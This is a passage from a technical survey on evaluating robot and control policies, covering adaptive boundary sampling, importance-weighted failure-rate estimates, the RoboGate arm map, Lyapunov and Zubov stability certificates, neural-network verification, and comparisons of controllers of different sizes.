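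A Gaussian process is most uncertain at the edges of the tested ranges, where points have neighbours on one side only, so rules that score each point separately keep choosing points there. A single pass-or-fail result carries so little information that it hardly reduces this uncertainty. In a six-axis problem, one of these rules placed 99 percent of its samples near an edge, compared with 47 percent for a quasi-random sequence. The rules that worked best with many axes estimated how much a new result would improve the whole map. Letham and colleagues conclude that every comparison of sampling rules should include random or quasi-random sampling.

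Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, measured how many trials adaptive selection saves on a real robot arm. The controller was π0, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions. They varied the object's position, the table height and the camera viewpoint, and ran all 2,331 valid combinations across three tasks, at about a minute each. This gave them a complete map for checking any sampling method. They then simulated testing with only 100 trials, the first 30 chosen at random. Adaptive selection typically matched the best accuracy of random selection with 20 to 40 fewer trials.

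That reduction is useful when each trial takes a person a minute, but it is far smaller than the reduction from repeated halving. Random selection was again a strong baseline. Liao and colleagues also scored partial progress, such as reaching the block without lifting it, so each trial gave them more information than a pass or fail would have. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a case where comparing two controllers took 80 pass-or-fail trials but only 18 trials with a continuous score.

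Adaptive sampling can miss a small pocket of failures between tested points, and more trials may not reveal it. A Gaussian process assumes that similar conditions give similar results, so it can assign low uncertainty to a region that contains such a pocket. Evans and Armellin raised the same objection to random simulation, but the problem is worse here because the sampling rule will stop choosing points where the estimated uncertainty is low. Reserving part of the budget for random points limits this risk.

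### What happens to the overall success rate

Rollouts chosen to locate the boundary fail more often than typical ones, so their raw success rate depends as much on how the tester chose the conditions as on the controller. Suppose difficult conditions make up 10 percent of expected use, and the controller fails in half of them and in 2 percent of the rest. Its failure rate in expected use is 6.8 percent. A tester who runs 1,000 rollouts in difficult conditions and 1,000 in the others will see about 520 failures, or 26 percent.

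If the tester knows how likely each condition was to enter the sample, weighting can remove the bias. Each failure is multiplied by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is how often condition x occurs in use and q(x) is how often the tester sampled it. Lipkis and Agogino use this correction in NASA work on autonomous systems, described in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*. In the example, a failure in a difficult condition counts as 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and any other failure counts as 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The weighted total is 500 × 0.2 + 20 × 1.8 = 136, and dividing by 2,000 gives 6.8 percent again.

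The correction fails if the tester never samples some condition that occurs in use. It also becomes noisy when a few failures carry very large weights. In the example, the 20 ordinary failures each count nine times as much as a difficult one, so a few more or fewer would noticeably change the estimate. The correction can't be used with the straddle rule, which picks the highest-scoring point and so provides no sampling probability q to divide by. *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for self-driving cars that searches for failures and estimates their rate at the same time. A simpler solution is to keep a separate random sample for the overall rate and use the adaptive runs only to locate the boundary. The binomial intervals above then apply to the random sample, but not to the pooled runs.

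### RoboGate's map of a robot arm

RoboGate, a tool for testing robot arms before deployment, comes with one of the largest public maps of this kind. The GitHub announcement, *RoboGate* by liveplex-cpu, credits the tool to the company AgentAI. The map's author works for AgentAI and so has an interest in making the map look useful.

The mapped controller is a hand-written script that picks up an object and places it elsewhere. The map therefore provides evidence about sampling methods and about that script, but little about how learned controllers fail. The developers did test several vision-language-action models separately.

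The main map covers a simulated Franka Panda arm and has eight axes:

- friction, from 0.05 to 1.2
- mass, from 0.05 to 2 kilograms
- how far the centre of mass is off-centre, from 0 to 0.4
- object size, from 2 to 12 centimetres
- error in the arm's joint angles, from 0 to 0.04 radians
- the number of obstacles, from none to five
- the object's shape
- its placement

The developers first ran 10,000 conditions from a Latin hypercube, and the arm succeeded in 33.3 percent of them. A second arm, the UR5e, succeeded in 74.3 percent of another 10,000 uniform runs. The two rates aren't a fair comparison of the arms, because the UR5e had a suction gripper, faced at most three obstacles and half as much joint error, and its object masses came from a scale that favours light objects.

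The 33.3 percent doesn't describe any real workplace either. A Latin hypercube samples size and mass independently, so the design allows a 2-centimetre cube weighing 2 kilograms, about 13 times as dense as gold. No controller will have to handle such a cube in a factory, but failures on it would still lower the average.

For the second stage, the developers ran 10,000 more conditions on the Franka, aiming for the zone where success rates are between 30 and 70 percent. They divided each continuous axis into ten bins, computed the success rate in each bin, and kept the range spanned by the bins in that zone.

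Looking at one axis at a time can miss much of a boundary. Suppose two conditions, x and y, both run from 0 to 1, and a controller succeeds whenever x is greater than y. The boundary is the diagonal of the square. The success rate at a given x, averaged over y, is x, and the success rate at a given y, averaged over x, is 1 − y. A method that keeps only values with success rates between 0.3 and 0.7 therefore keeps x and y between 0.3 and 0.7. That smaller square contains only the middle 40 percent of the diagonal.

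The developers also reserved 30 percent of the second stage for objects with friction below 0.3 and mass of at least half a kilogram, because early results suggested a steep change there. According to their final formula, the success rate in that region is at most about 31 percent, so nearly all of those runs were on the failure side of the boundary. Only 31.1 percent of the focused runs landed in the intended zone, whereas the developers had expected about 40 percent from sampling the narrowed ranges evenly.

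### Checking the boundary formula

From the Franka runs, the developers fitted a logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds of success. With μ for friction and m for mass in kilograms, it is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = −1.469 + 3.691μ − 0.419m − 1.400μm.

The left side is zero when p is 50 percent, so the boundary is

μ = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m).

The developers write that a 0.1-kilogram object needs friction above 0.43 for a 50 percent chance of success, which matches the formula. They put the threshold for a 1-kilogram object at 0.62, but the formula gives 1.888/2.291, or about 0.82. The formula gives 0.62 for an object of roughly 0.64 kilograms. Someone who relied on the text would accept a 1-kilogram object with a friction of 0.65, although the formula predicts only a 40 percent chance of success.

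The developers also misread how friction and mass combine. They write that low friction and high mass together are worse than either alone would predict, but the negative coefficient on μm in their model means the opposite on the log-odds scale. At a friction of 1.0, raising the mass from 0.1 to 1.5 kilograms cuts the predicted success rate from 88 to 38 percent. At a friction of 0.1, the same increase cuts it from 24 to 13 percent, a much smaller drop even in log-odds. Higher friction therefore helps much less when the object is heavy, and the controller usually fails on slippery objects whatever their mass.

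A 50 percent success rate is also a low standard for a factory. The formula's highest prediction in the tested range is just under 95 percent, for the lightest object with the most friction. If the formula is right, no combination of mass and friction in that range falls inside the 95 percent envelope when success is averaged over the other six axes.

The developers also estimated a separate 50 percent threshold for each continuous axis, with intervals from refitting on resampled data:

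| Condition | Tested range | Threshold | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 0.05 to 1.2 | 0.492 | 0.450 to 0.545 |
| Mass (kg) | 0.05 to 2.0 | 0.422 | 0.097 to 0.747 |
| Centre-of-mass offset | 0 to 0.4 | 0.019 | 0.005 to 0.055 |
| Size (m) | 0.02 to 0.12 | 0.045 | 0.027 to 0.058 |
| Joint error (rad) | 0 to 0.04 | 0.010 | 0.0004 to 0.020 |

Even with 20,000 runs, the interval for mass covers a third of the tested range, mainly because the mass limit depends on friction. By the formula, the limit is about 0.18 kilograms at a friction of 0.45 and 0.96 kilograms at a friction of 0.8. A threshold for mass alone averages over the mix of friction values in the runs, and the focused stage changed that mix.

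The friction threshold has the same weakness, although it looks more precise. The developers suggest that users could adopt it as a rule against handling objects with friction below 0.49. That rule would allow a 1-kilogram object with a friction of 0.5, yet the formula gives this object a 32 percent chance of success. The threshold for centre-of-mass offset is even less informative, because the developers detected no effect of that condition in their risk model.

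Single-axis tests aren't always this misleading. Liao and colleagues found that the effects of a new camera viewpoint and a new table height on their robot roughly added up, so separate tests would have predicted their combined effect fairly well. A tester can't know whether effects will add up without running some combinations.

The developers support focused sampling with a rise in AUC from 0.754 to 0.780. AUC is the chance that a risk model gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The gain is small and may not come from the focusing, because the model that scored 0.754 was fitted to 10,000 uniform runs and the one that scored 0.780 was fitted to 20,000 runs in total. Elsewhere the developers give the same 0.754 for 20,000 uniform runs, and they describe their figure for a purely boundary-focused design as an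 estimate. A convincing test would use 20,000 runs for each design and score both models on the same fresh, uniformly drawn conditions. It would also check whether conditions with a predicted success rate of 70 percent succeed about 70 percent of the time, since a model can rank conditions well and still put the boundary in the wrong place.

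## Finding rare failures and proving regions stable

Suppose a controller must fail in no more than 1 rollout in 100,000. To show this at 95 percent confidence, a tester needs about 300,000 independent rollouts without a failure, according to the zero-failure formula. At one rollout per second, that takes three and a half days. A simulator that renders camera images may need a minute per rollout, which would extend the test to nearly seven months.

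A controller with a true failure rate of 1 in 200,000 is twice as reliable as required, but it has only a 22 percent chance of passing this test by completing 300,000 rollouts without a failure. Passing also doesn't show where the controller would fail. Measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 10 percent takes about 100 failures, and so about 10 million rollouts. Testers can learn more by choosing rollouts that are more likely to fail, or by proving that a whole region is safe.

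### Searching for the worst rollout

An evolutionary search treats each condition as a candidate. For the pendulum, a candidate might be a start state and a list of 200 pushes, one per time step. The program runs 100 random candidates and scores each by how far the rod tips. It keeps the 20 with the largest tilts, makes new candidates by mixing pairs of them and adding small random changes, and repeats. The search needs a graded score, such as the robustness measure described earlier, because with a pass-or-fail score all 100 candidates would tie until one failed by luck.

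The worst rollout may be one that would practically never happen. A search that can choose 200 pushes can time each one to hit the rod as it leans. Adaptive stress testing avoids this by penalizing unlikely disturbances. An opposing algorithm, often trained by reinforcement learning, picks the disturbances step by step. It receives a large reward if the controller fails and a penalty for each disturbance equal to minus the logarithm of its probability, so the highest-scoring failure is the most likely one.

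Suppose the pushes are independent and follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1 unit. A sequence of pushes is then less likely than no pushes at all by a factor of e raised to half the sum of its squared pushes. That factor is e⁸ for a single push of 4 units and e⁴⁰ for 20 pushes of 2 units each. If both sequences drop the rod, the single push is e³², or about 80 trillion, times as likely. A search for the largest tilt might return either sequence.

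Anyone can replay a failure found this way, and an engineer can work on fixing it. But a single failure doesn't show how often the controller fails. The failure rate is the total probability of all failing sequences, and two controllers with the same most likely failure can have very different totals. A search that finds no failures doesn't bound the rate either, because the sequences it tries aren't independent draws from the conditions of use.

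### Estimating a rare failure rate

Importance sampling does estimate the rate. The tester draws conditions from a distribution q under which failures are common, then corrects for this with the weights p(x)/q(x) from the previous section. With n rollouts, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/n) Σ F(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where F(xᵢ) is 1 if rollout i fails and 0 if it succeeds.

Suppose the rod receives one push per rollout, from the same bell curve as before, and the controller drops it whenever a clockwise push exceeds 4.265 units. This happens once in 100,000 rollouts. The tester instead draws pushes from a bell curve centred on 4.265, so about half the rollouts fail. A failure at the threshold gets a weight of about 1/8,900, and a failure from a push one unit stronger gets about 1/630,000. Over all the rollouts, the weights average about 1 in 100,000. About 480 rollouts give a standard error of 10 percent,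 while plain sampling needs 10 million.

This example is easy because we know where the failures are. If the controller also drops the rod after anticlockwise pushes above 4.265 units, the true rate is twice as high. The shifted sample will almost never contain such a push, so the estimate stays at 1 in 100,000 and its standard error looks just as small. A search beforehand can show where to centre the sampling, but the tester has to find every important kind of failure.

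Long sequences can also let a few rollouts dominate the estimate, because the weights of the individual steps multiply. If the tester shifts each of 200 pushes by only 0.3 units, the rollouts' weights typically vary by a factor of about 70 in either direction.

### What a Lyapunov function proves

Sampling and search examine a finite number of rollouts, whereas a proof can cover every start in a region. The usual tool is a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number V(x) that behaves like height in a bowl with the target at the bottom. For a closed loop that moves according to ẋ = f(x), with the target at zero, Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025), in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, state the conditions as

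- V(0) = 0
- V(x) > 0 for every other x
- ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0 for every other x.

The last condition means that V falls along every trajectory. For systems that move in discrete steps, Yang and colleagues require V(x(t+1)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x(t)), so V shrinks by at least a fixed fraction κ at each step.

These conditions usually hold only in some region around the target, and a trajectory can leave that region while V is still falling, after which V may rise again. A trajectory cannot leave a sublevel set, the set of states where V(x) ≤ c, if the set is bounded and lies inside the region, because V starts at or below c and only falls. Every trajectory that starts in the set therefore leads to the target, so the set is guaranteed to be part of the region of attraction.

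Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a controller that moves a point on a plane 10 percent closer to its target at each step. If V is the squared distance from the target, V falls by 19 percent per step. Suppose we check the conditions inside a square from −1 to 1 on each axis. The largest sublevel set that fits is a circle covering 79 percent of the square, but points that start in the corners also stay inside the square. Yang and colleagues therefore certify the overlap between a sublevel set and the square, after checking that no step from the overlap leaves the square. Here, the overlap can be the whole square. The true region of attraction is the whole plane.

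There is no general method for finding V for a nonlinear system, so researchers often train a second neural network to represent it. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos use V(x) = (φ(x) − φ(0))² + xᵀPx, where φ is the network and P is a matrix that makes the second term positive everywhere except at zero. This V meets the first two conditions whatever the network's weights are, but the third still has to be checked at every state.

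### How a verifier covers every state

A verifier can check infinitely many states at once by computing with ranges instead of single numbers. Evans and Armellin give the rules of this interval arithmetic:

- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]
- [a, b] × [c, d] runs from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd.

A neural network combines additions and multiplications with simple functions such as max(0, x). A program can therefore pass a whole box of states through the network and compute a range that contains every possible output for those states.

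The range is often too wide. Subtracting [a, b] from itself gives [a − b, b − a] instead of zero, because the rules treat the two copies as unrelated. Take a tiny network with the output

y = max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x),

and suppose we want to prove that y is never negative for x between −1 and 1. The first term lies in [0, 2] and the second in [0, 1], so y lies in [−1, 2], which doesn't settle the question. Now split the range at zero. For x in [−1, 0], the terms lie in [0, 1] and [0, 0], so y lies in [0, 1]. For x in [0, 1], they lie in [1, 2] and [0, 1], so y lies in [0, 2]. Neither range includes a negative number, which completes the proof.

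*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) explains that modern verifiers bound each output with sloping lines rather than constants, which preserves some of the relation between terms. In a procedure called branch-and-bound, a verifier splits the box of inputs, or splits a neuron into an "on" case and an "off" case, and checks each piece. It stops when every piece passes or one yields a counterexample.

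A Lyapunov check is convenient because it covers only one step or one instant. If the Lyapunov function V decreases at every state in the region, it decreases along every trajectory there. The alternative is to propagate a box of start states through the closed loop for the whole rollout, and the overestimate of the reachable states at each step then carries into the next.

### A two-stage method based on Zubov's equation

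The Lyapunov conditions guarantee part of the region of attraction, but a small part satisfies them as well as a large one. Zubov's theorem describes the whole region. It uses a function W that is 0 at the target, lies between 0 and 1 elsewhere in the region, approaches 1 at the edge and satisfies

∇W(x)·f(x) = −Ψ(x)(1 − W(x)),

where Ψ is positive away from the target. One such W adds up the distance from the target along the whole trajectory and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. A start that never converges has an infinite total, so its W is 1.

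In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) used this equation to train a controller and its certificate together. In the first stage, they drew training states from both inside and outside the current estimate of the region. Purely random draws would mostly land outside, because the final region for a cart-pole (a cart balancing a pole) fills less than 1 percent of the training box. They also enlarged the box whenever converging trajectories reached beyond it. In the second stage, they searched for states where V failed to fall and retrained the networks on them.

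Li and colleagues did the proof with α,β-CROWN, a neural-network verifier that Yang and colleagues had also used. The design of their V doesn't force it to be exactly zero at the target, so V is bound to violate the conditions at some states very close to the target. They therefore left out a small core around the target and proved that every trajectory from the certified region enters the core and stays there. In their examples, the core takes up less than 0.1 percent of the region.

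They trained each system five times and compared the results with three earlier methods, including those of Yang and colleagues and of Shi, Hsieh and Zhang (2024). With the new method, the region passed the check in every training run on every system, although the check became weaker as the number of state variables grew.

| System | State variables | Best earlier volume (success rate) | New volume | Gain | Check on new region |
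|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 20.2 (80%) | 57.6 | 2.9× | Proof |
| Double integrator | 2 | 130.3 (60%) | 302.5 | 2.3× | Proof |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 487.5 (80%) | 2,946.5 | 6.0× | Proof |
| Pendulum, weaker motor | 2 | 306.3 (40%) | 1,169.2 | 3.8× | Proof |
| Path tracking, wide steering limit | 2 | 24.1 (100%) | 122.0 | 5.1× | Proof |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 0.93 (20%) | 306.1 | 330× | Proof |
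| Vertical take-off aircraft | 6 | 49.9 (80%) | 19,100 | 380× | Counterexample search |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 6 | 44.5 (80%) | 6.6 million | 150,000× | Counterexample search |
| Quadrotor in 3D | 12 | None | 1.2 billion | – | Sampled rollouts |

Volumes are comparable only within a row, because each system has its own units. Li and colleagues describe the gains as 5 to 150,000 times, but three of the two-variable systems gained less than 5 times. The largest proved gain is 330 times, and the earlier cart-pole figure comes from the only successful run of five. The earlier methods also used discrete-time models, while the new one uses continuous time. A larger region can come from a better controller or a better certificate, and the comparison doesn't separate the two.

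Even the weaker pendulum motor can exert 1.02 times the maximum torque from gravity, so it can hold the rod still at any angle, unlike the Gym motor.

For the planar quadrotor, Li and colleagues proved the narrower property that trajectories starting in a certain smaller set never leave it, but this doesn't show that they reach the target. For the 3D quadrotor, more than a million sampled rollouts all converged, but a longer search could often find states where V failed to decrease. If the starts were independent draws, a million rollouts without a failure put the failure rate below about 3 in a million. That is strong statistical evidence, but it doesn't prove that every start converges.

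In another experiment, Li and colleagues stopped after the first training stage. Every cart-pole and planar-quadrotor run passed the sampled-rollout check, but none passed the counterexample search needed for a proof. The controllers may still have worked from every starting state in the region, since a state where V rises invalidates the certificate even if the rollout from that state converges.

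### Spacecraft controllers and uncertain models

Evans and Armellin assessed a network that steers a spacecraft towards a docking target. Instead of individual rollouts, they used polynomials that map a whole box of start positions to the closest approach. They split boxes where the polynomials were inaccurate and bounded the results with interval arithmetic. An approach was acceptable if it missed by at most 5 metres and 0.01 metres per second. The program divided a 110 by 300 metre rectangle of start positions into 35 boxes and cleared 30 of them, covering 92.2 percent of the area.

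The other five boxes may still be safe, because interval bounds overestimate the true range and finer splitting might clear some of them. The 92.2 percent figure isn't strictly proved, because Evans and Armellin estimated the error by extrapolating from the size of the polynomials' terms, and the true error could be larger. They also varied only the start position, not the start velocity.

Their second controller, for a flight from Earth to Mars, did much worse. In two directions, even a tiny deviation from the planned start put the spacecraft in a box where its arrival speed could exceed the limit. Evans and Armellin conclude that such a controller may need retraining before use.

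*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) describes a docking benchmark on which no entry in a 2025 verification competition certified the full start region. The verifier has to follow the boxes for more than 850 time steps. One of the learned controllers in the study did better in tests than another but was harder to certify. It had no failures in any test across the evaluation region, but the researchers had to change five cells of its policy before they could certify it. The other failed in tests outside the required start region, yet it passed certification unchanged.

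In *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026), a language model proposes numerical parameters for an explicit spacecraft control law and its certificate, and a verifier accepts or rejects them. The spacecraft runs only the explicit law, so nobody has to verify a neural network or trust the language model.

A certificate can also fail when the modelled system varies. Serry, Fitzsimmons and Liu (2026), in *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems*, required V to decrease for every disturbance in a given set. They compared certificates trained with and without disturbances on three small systems, one of which was a rod whose pivot could be up to 4 percent of the rod's length from its expected position. The certificates trained without disturbances covered larger regions when the disturbances were ignored, but failed on two of the three systems, including the rod, when they were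 included. Simple ellipsoids still gave reasonable regions on all three, and the certificates trained with disturbances gave the largest. The systems had only two or three state variables, and the networks represented V rather than the controller.

### Cost, unproved regions and the model

Splitting every axis of a box into eight parts gives 64 smaller boxes when there are two state variables and about 69 billion when there are twelve. Verifiers split only where necessary, but computing time still rises steeply with the number of variables. Li and colleagues' two-variable proofs took about four seconds each, while the cart-pole proof took 21 hours and the narrower quadrotor proof took 58 hours. An older solver, dReal, took between two minutes and 11 hours for the two-variable systems and returned no answer for the cart-pole.

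Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, proved that checking Lyapunov functions built from max(0, x) neurons is co-NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case, though typical cases can be much easier. Their program divides the state space into regions where the function is linear, so it can check whether the function is positive using only the corners of each region. It certified a pendulum with a small neural controller in 11 seconds, compared with about ten minutes for Li and colleagues' method on the same task.

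Certification time doesn't depend only on the number of state variables. Yarbrough and colleagues certified a ten-variable epidemic model, which has no neural controller, in 77 seconds. A two-joint robot arm with four variables took 53 minutes, close to their one-hour limit. Its controller had four layers of 64 neurons, and the proof covered joint angles of up to 22.5 degrees.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) puts the practical limit for formal verification at a few thousand neurons. That seems too low for networks checked in isolation, where Akinwande and colleagues report that modern verifiers scale to large networks. But they agree that verifiers can't yet handle the network sizes and dynamics of real autonomous systems in closed loop. Formal Lyapunov checks also require the network's weights and the system's equations, which an outside tester may not have.

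The certified region is usually smaller than the true one, because V may have the wrong shape and the verifier's bounds are conservative. A map should therefore mark starting states outside the certified region as unproved rather than as failures. Showing that the controller fails from one of these states requires a failing rollout or a separate proof. For example, some learned pendulum controllers have been proved to have orbits that never settle upright. Plotting the certified region and the sampled boundary on the same map shows where the controller seems to work but nobody has proved that it does.

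A proof also depends on its assumptions being true. Li and colleagues checked published controllers from an earlier method and found that the one for the double integrator, a cart on a frictionless track, still applied a force of 0.37 when the cart was at rest on the target. The cart therefore wouldn't stay there, so the claimed proof of convergence was invalid.

A valid proof covers only the equations that the verifier used. A continuous-time certificate for the pendulum doesn't automatically apply to PyTorch's version, which uses 0.05-second steps, and it doesn't cover friction, sensor noise or delay unless the equations include them. If the controller responds late, a rod that starts inside the certified region may still fall.

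## Comparing controllers of different sizes and architectures

A map describes only one controller, but anyone choosing between controllers will also want to know whether a larger network, or one with a different architecture, would succeed in more conditions. A network's architecture is how its parts connect, including whether it keeps a memory of earlier observations. Researchers have tested short formulas, networks of ten neurons and networks of a thousand layers, but in most of these comparisons something besides size also changed.

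### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Researchers rarely train small and large controllers in the same way, so the effects of size are easy to confuse with those of training method. They often train a small controller to imitate a large one, and they often give large controllers more data. In reinforcement learning, the controller also collects its own data, so a network that explores better ends up with better data.

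Comparisons between learned and classical controllers have a similar problem. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2025) examines it for a quadrotor (a four-propeller drone) carrying an arm whose tip must follow a fast path. Earlier studies had often favoured the learned controller by giving it better access to the task's objective, to representative data for setting its parameters and to information about the path ahead. Any of these advantages can lead to a wrong conclusion about which controller is better. A comparison of two networks should also equalise these three factors, along with tuning effort and test conditions.

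Comparing controllers of different sizes also requires several training runs per size. Dash's 20 grid-world networks had different random seeds, and their success rates ranged from 26 to 67 percent. If the rates follow a bell curve, this range suggests a standard deviation of about 11 points. With five seeds per size, the difference between two sizes has a standard error of about 7 points, so a gap of 10 points could easily be due to chance.

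The rule for combining training runs also affects the comparison. In *User-Conditioned Neural Control Policies for Mobile Robotics*, Bauersfeld, Kaufmann and Scaramuzza (2022) trained each of their drone-racing controllers three times. When they compared architectures, they used the best of the three runs, and their preferred design was 0.54 percent slower than specialist controllers. The same design, at the size they chose, was 2.09 percent slower than the specialists in their comparison of sizes, where they averaged the runs. A reader who compared one study's best run with another study's average could mistake a difference like this for an effect of architecture.

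### Formulas and networks on two toy tasks

Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, compared controllers of very different sizes on the Gym pendulum and on a cart-pole that has to swing its pole up. They examined whether a short formula would still work as a controller if the simulator changed slightly. Engineers often hope to replace a deep network with such a formula because people can read and check it more easily.

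One of the pendulum controllers was a formula that Landajuela and colleagues had published earlier:

u = −7.08 sin θ − (13.39 sin θ + 3.12ω) / cos θ + 0.27.

Cyranka and colleagues made the other controllers themselves. They trained a deep network with TD3, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and sampled states from its training data. They then used a program to search for formulas that reproduced the network's outputs, and trained a ten-neuron network to reproduce them too. The copies performed badly at first, with one formula earning a mean return of only −1,061, so the team tuned them further to raise their mean return.

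They then changed the rule for computing the next state. Gym's rule, the semi-implicit Euler scheme, moves the rod using its new velocity, while the explicit scheme uses the old one. The table gives each controller's mean return over 100 runs.

| Pendulum controller | Semi-implicit, 0.05 s (Gym) | Explicit, 0.05 s | Semi-implicit, 0.025 s | Explicit, 0.025 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published formula | −150 | −703 | −318 | −994 |
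| Formula tuned by evolutionary search | −165 | −659 | −331 | −1,020 |
| Formula tuned by gradients | −207 | −604 | −431 | −910 |
| 10-neuron network | −157 | −304 | −311 | −290 |
| Deep network | −149 | −138 | −298 | −278 |

In Gym's own simulator, the published formula and the deep network perform almost equally well. Switching to the explicit scheme with the same time step lowers the formula's return to −703 and raises the deep network's slightly, to −138.

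Scores for the shorter time step can't be compared directly with those for the longer one, because a run of the same duration has twice as many steps and so accumulates about twice the penalty even if the rod moves in the same way. The deep network's change from −149 to −298 is exactly this doubling. The published formula's −318 is only slightly worse than double its score at the longer step, so halving the step did little harm to its average under the semi-implicit scheme. The ten-neuron network did badly under the explicit scheme only with the longer step.

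Some of the formulas' losses come from the explicit scheme's error, which adds energy to a swinging rod. For small swings around the bottom without torque, each 0.05-second step enlarges the swing by about 1.9 percent. But this error can't explain all the losses. Cyranka and colleagues proved that under the published formula the rod can repeat a cycle forever without settling upright, and that such cycles exist under both schemes for steps as short as 0.001 seconds. The two schemes almost agree at that step length, so the formula itself probably causes the cycle. In Gym's simulator, however, the rod reached upright from all 100 starts they plotted.

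### Searching for runs that never recover

Cyranka and colleagues also searched for rare bad runs. They used an evolutionary search to look for starting states with the largest total penalty, and a second program to check whether the resulting run was close to an exact cycle.

To prove that a cycle exists, they listed its states in order and wrote G for all the mismatches between one state's successor and the next state on the list. The last state has to lead back to the first, give or take full turns of the rod. An exact cycle has G = 0. Starting from an approximate cycle and a matrix A that roughly inverts the derivative of G, the program bounds three quantities:

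- Y, the size of the correction AG at the approximate cycle
- Z₀, the error in A as an inverse
- Z₂, the most that A times the derivative changes within a distance r* of the approximate cycle.

If Z₀ + Z₂ is below 1 and Y/(1 − Z₀ − Z₂) is at most r*, exactly one true cycle lies within r* of the computed one. For example, if Y = 10⁻¹⁰ and Z₀ + Z₂ = 0.5, the true cycle is within 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the computed one. Interval arithmetic accounts for rounding errors, so the cycle can't be an artefact of them.

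On the pendulum, the formula tuned by gradients had a proven cycle even in the simulator used to tune it. The search found no stable cycle for the deep network, whose worst run in Gym's simulator scored −426 over 1,000 steps, compared with −927 for the ten-neuron network and −874 for the published formula.

One of the tuned formulas scored −9,869.6, which is 1,000 times −π², the score of a rod that hangs straight down and never moves. This is less alarming than it looks because, although both tuned formulas give zero torque in exactly that state, they push in the direction of any small movement, so a slight nudge should set the rod swinging.

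On the cart-pole, the three controllers were a longer formula, a network with 25 neurons and a deep network with layers of 400 and 300 neurons. In the training simulator, which used the explicit scheme, the formula had a mean return of 334 out of a possible 500, the small network 333 and the deep network 383. Under the semi-implicit scheme, the deep network again had the highest mean, at 381, followed by the small network at 273 and the formula at 220.

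The worst runs don't follow this order. For the search, Cyranka and colleagues let the run continue after the cart left its track, and they subtracted half the squared speeds of the cart and the pole from the score. Without the penalty, a controller could score well by holding the pole up while the cart sped away, as the formula did in one run. The table gives the worst scores the search found over 2,000 steps.

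| Cart-pole controller | Explicit, 0.01 s (training) | Semi-implicit, 0.01 s | Explicit, 0.005 s | Semi-implicit, 0.005 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | −29,878 | −41,447 | −8,694 | −11,204 |
| 25-neuron network | −521 | −2,684,697 | −2,344 | −798,442 |
| Deep network | 227 | 307 | −1,182 | −396,075 |

The deep network's worst run is better than those of the other controllers in three of the four columns, but in the fourth it is about 35 times as bad as the formula's. The 25-neuron network does far better than the formula under the explicit scheme but far worse under the semi-implicit one. In 100 ordinary runs under the semi-implicit scheme, its average penalty was 1,413 with a standard deviation of 9,670, so a few very bad runs probably account for much of the average.

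Cyranka and colleagues proved that the deep cart-pole network also has cycles, at step sizes within 2 percent of 0.01 and 0.005 seconds. In these mild cycles, the pole wobbles near upright instead of settling. The researchers know of no earlier proof of this kind for a deep network controller.

They conclude that robustness grows with the number of parameters, but the experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of training method. The deep networks were trained by reinforcement learning, while the small networks and their own formulas were copies, tuned to raise the average score in one simulator. That tuning did not select for controllers that also work in another simulator. The spreads in their tables also leave out variation between training runs, because they come from repeated runs of one controller. Training a ten-neuron network directly with TD3 and copying a deep network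 into another deep network would help separate the effects of size and training method.

### A drone controller with 2,084 parameters

A small controller can also cover a wide range of conditions. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained a network with only 2,084 parameters to fly many different quadrotors without retraining. The network is recurrent, so it carries a hidden state from one step to the next and can infer what kind of drone it is flying from the drone's response to earlier commands.

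Eschmann and colleagues first generated 1,000 simulated quadrotors with masses from 20 grams to 5 kilograms and thrust-to-weight ratios (maximum thrust divided by weight) from 1.5 to 5. They used reinforcement learning to train a separate teacher network for each quadrotor. Each teacher had more than three times as many parameters as the final network and received motor speeds and outside forces as inputs, which the final network did not.

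The small network, the "student", then learned to reproduce the teachers' motor commands. For the first ten rounds it learned from flights that the teachers controlled. After that the student flew, and the matching teacher supplied the correct command for each state the student reached, so the training data covered the student's own mistakes. Cyranka's small controllers instead learned from states that the deep network had visited during its own training, with only one version of the machine. Either difference might explain why one copy is brittle and the other is not, but neither study tested which matters.

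Eschmann and colleagues first tried to train a single recurrent network on all the drones directly by reinforcement learning, but saw no sign that it was converging. They report that an earlier adaptive drone controller had 114,872 parameters, about 55 times as many as their small network, and had flown only two fairly similar drones. The small network's ability to fly a wider range of drones therefore seems to come from its training and memory rather than its size, although the two studies used different tests.

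Eschmann and colleagues also varied the student's size and the number of teachers, and tested the results on seven simulated quadrotors that weren't among the 1,000. The test measures breadth only through flight length, which is how long the drone stayed within set limits. Even students with few teachers could stabilise the drones from difficult starts. They kept all 1,000 teachers because training happens only once, and chose a hidden state of only 16 numbers because any extra computation is repeated throughout every flight. The final network uses less than 10 percent of the available computing power even on the weakest flight computer.

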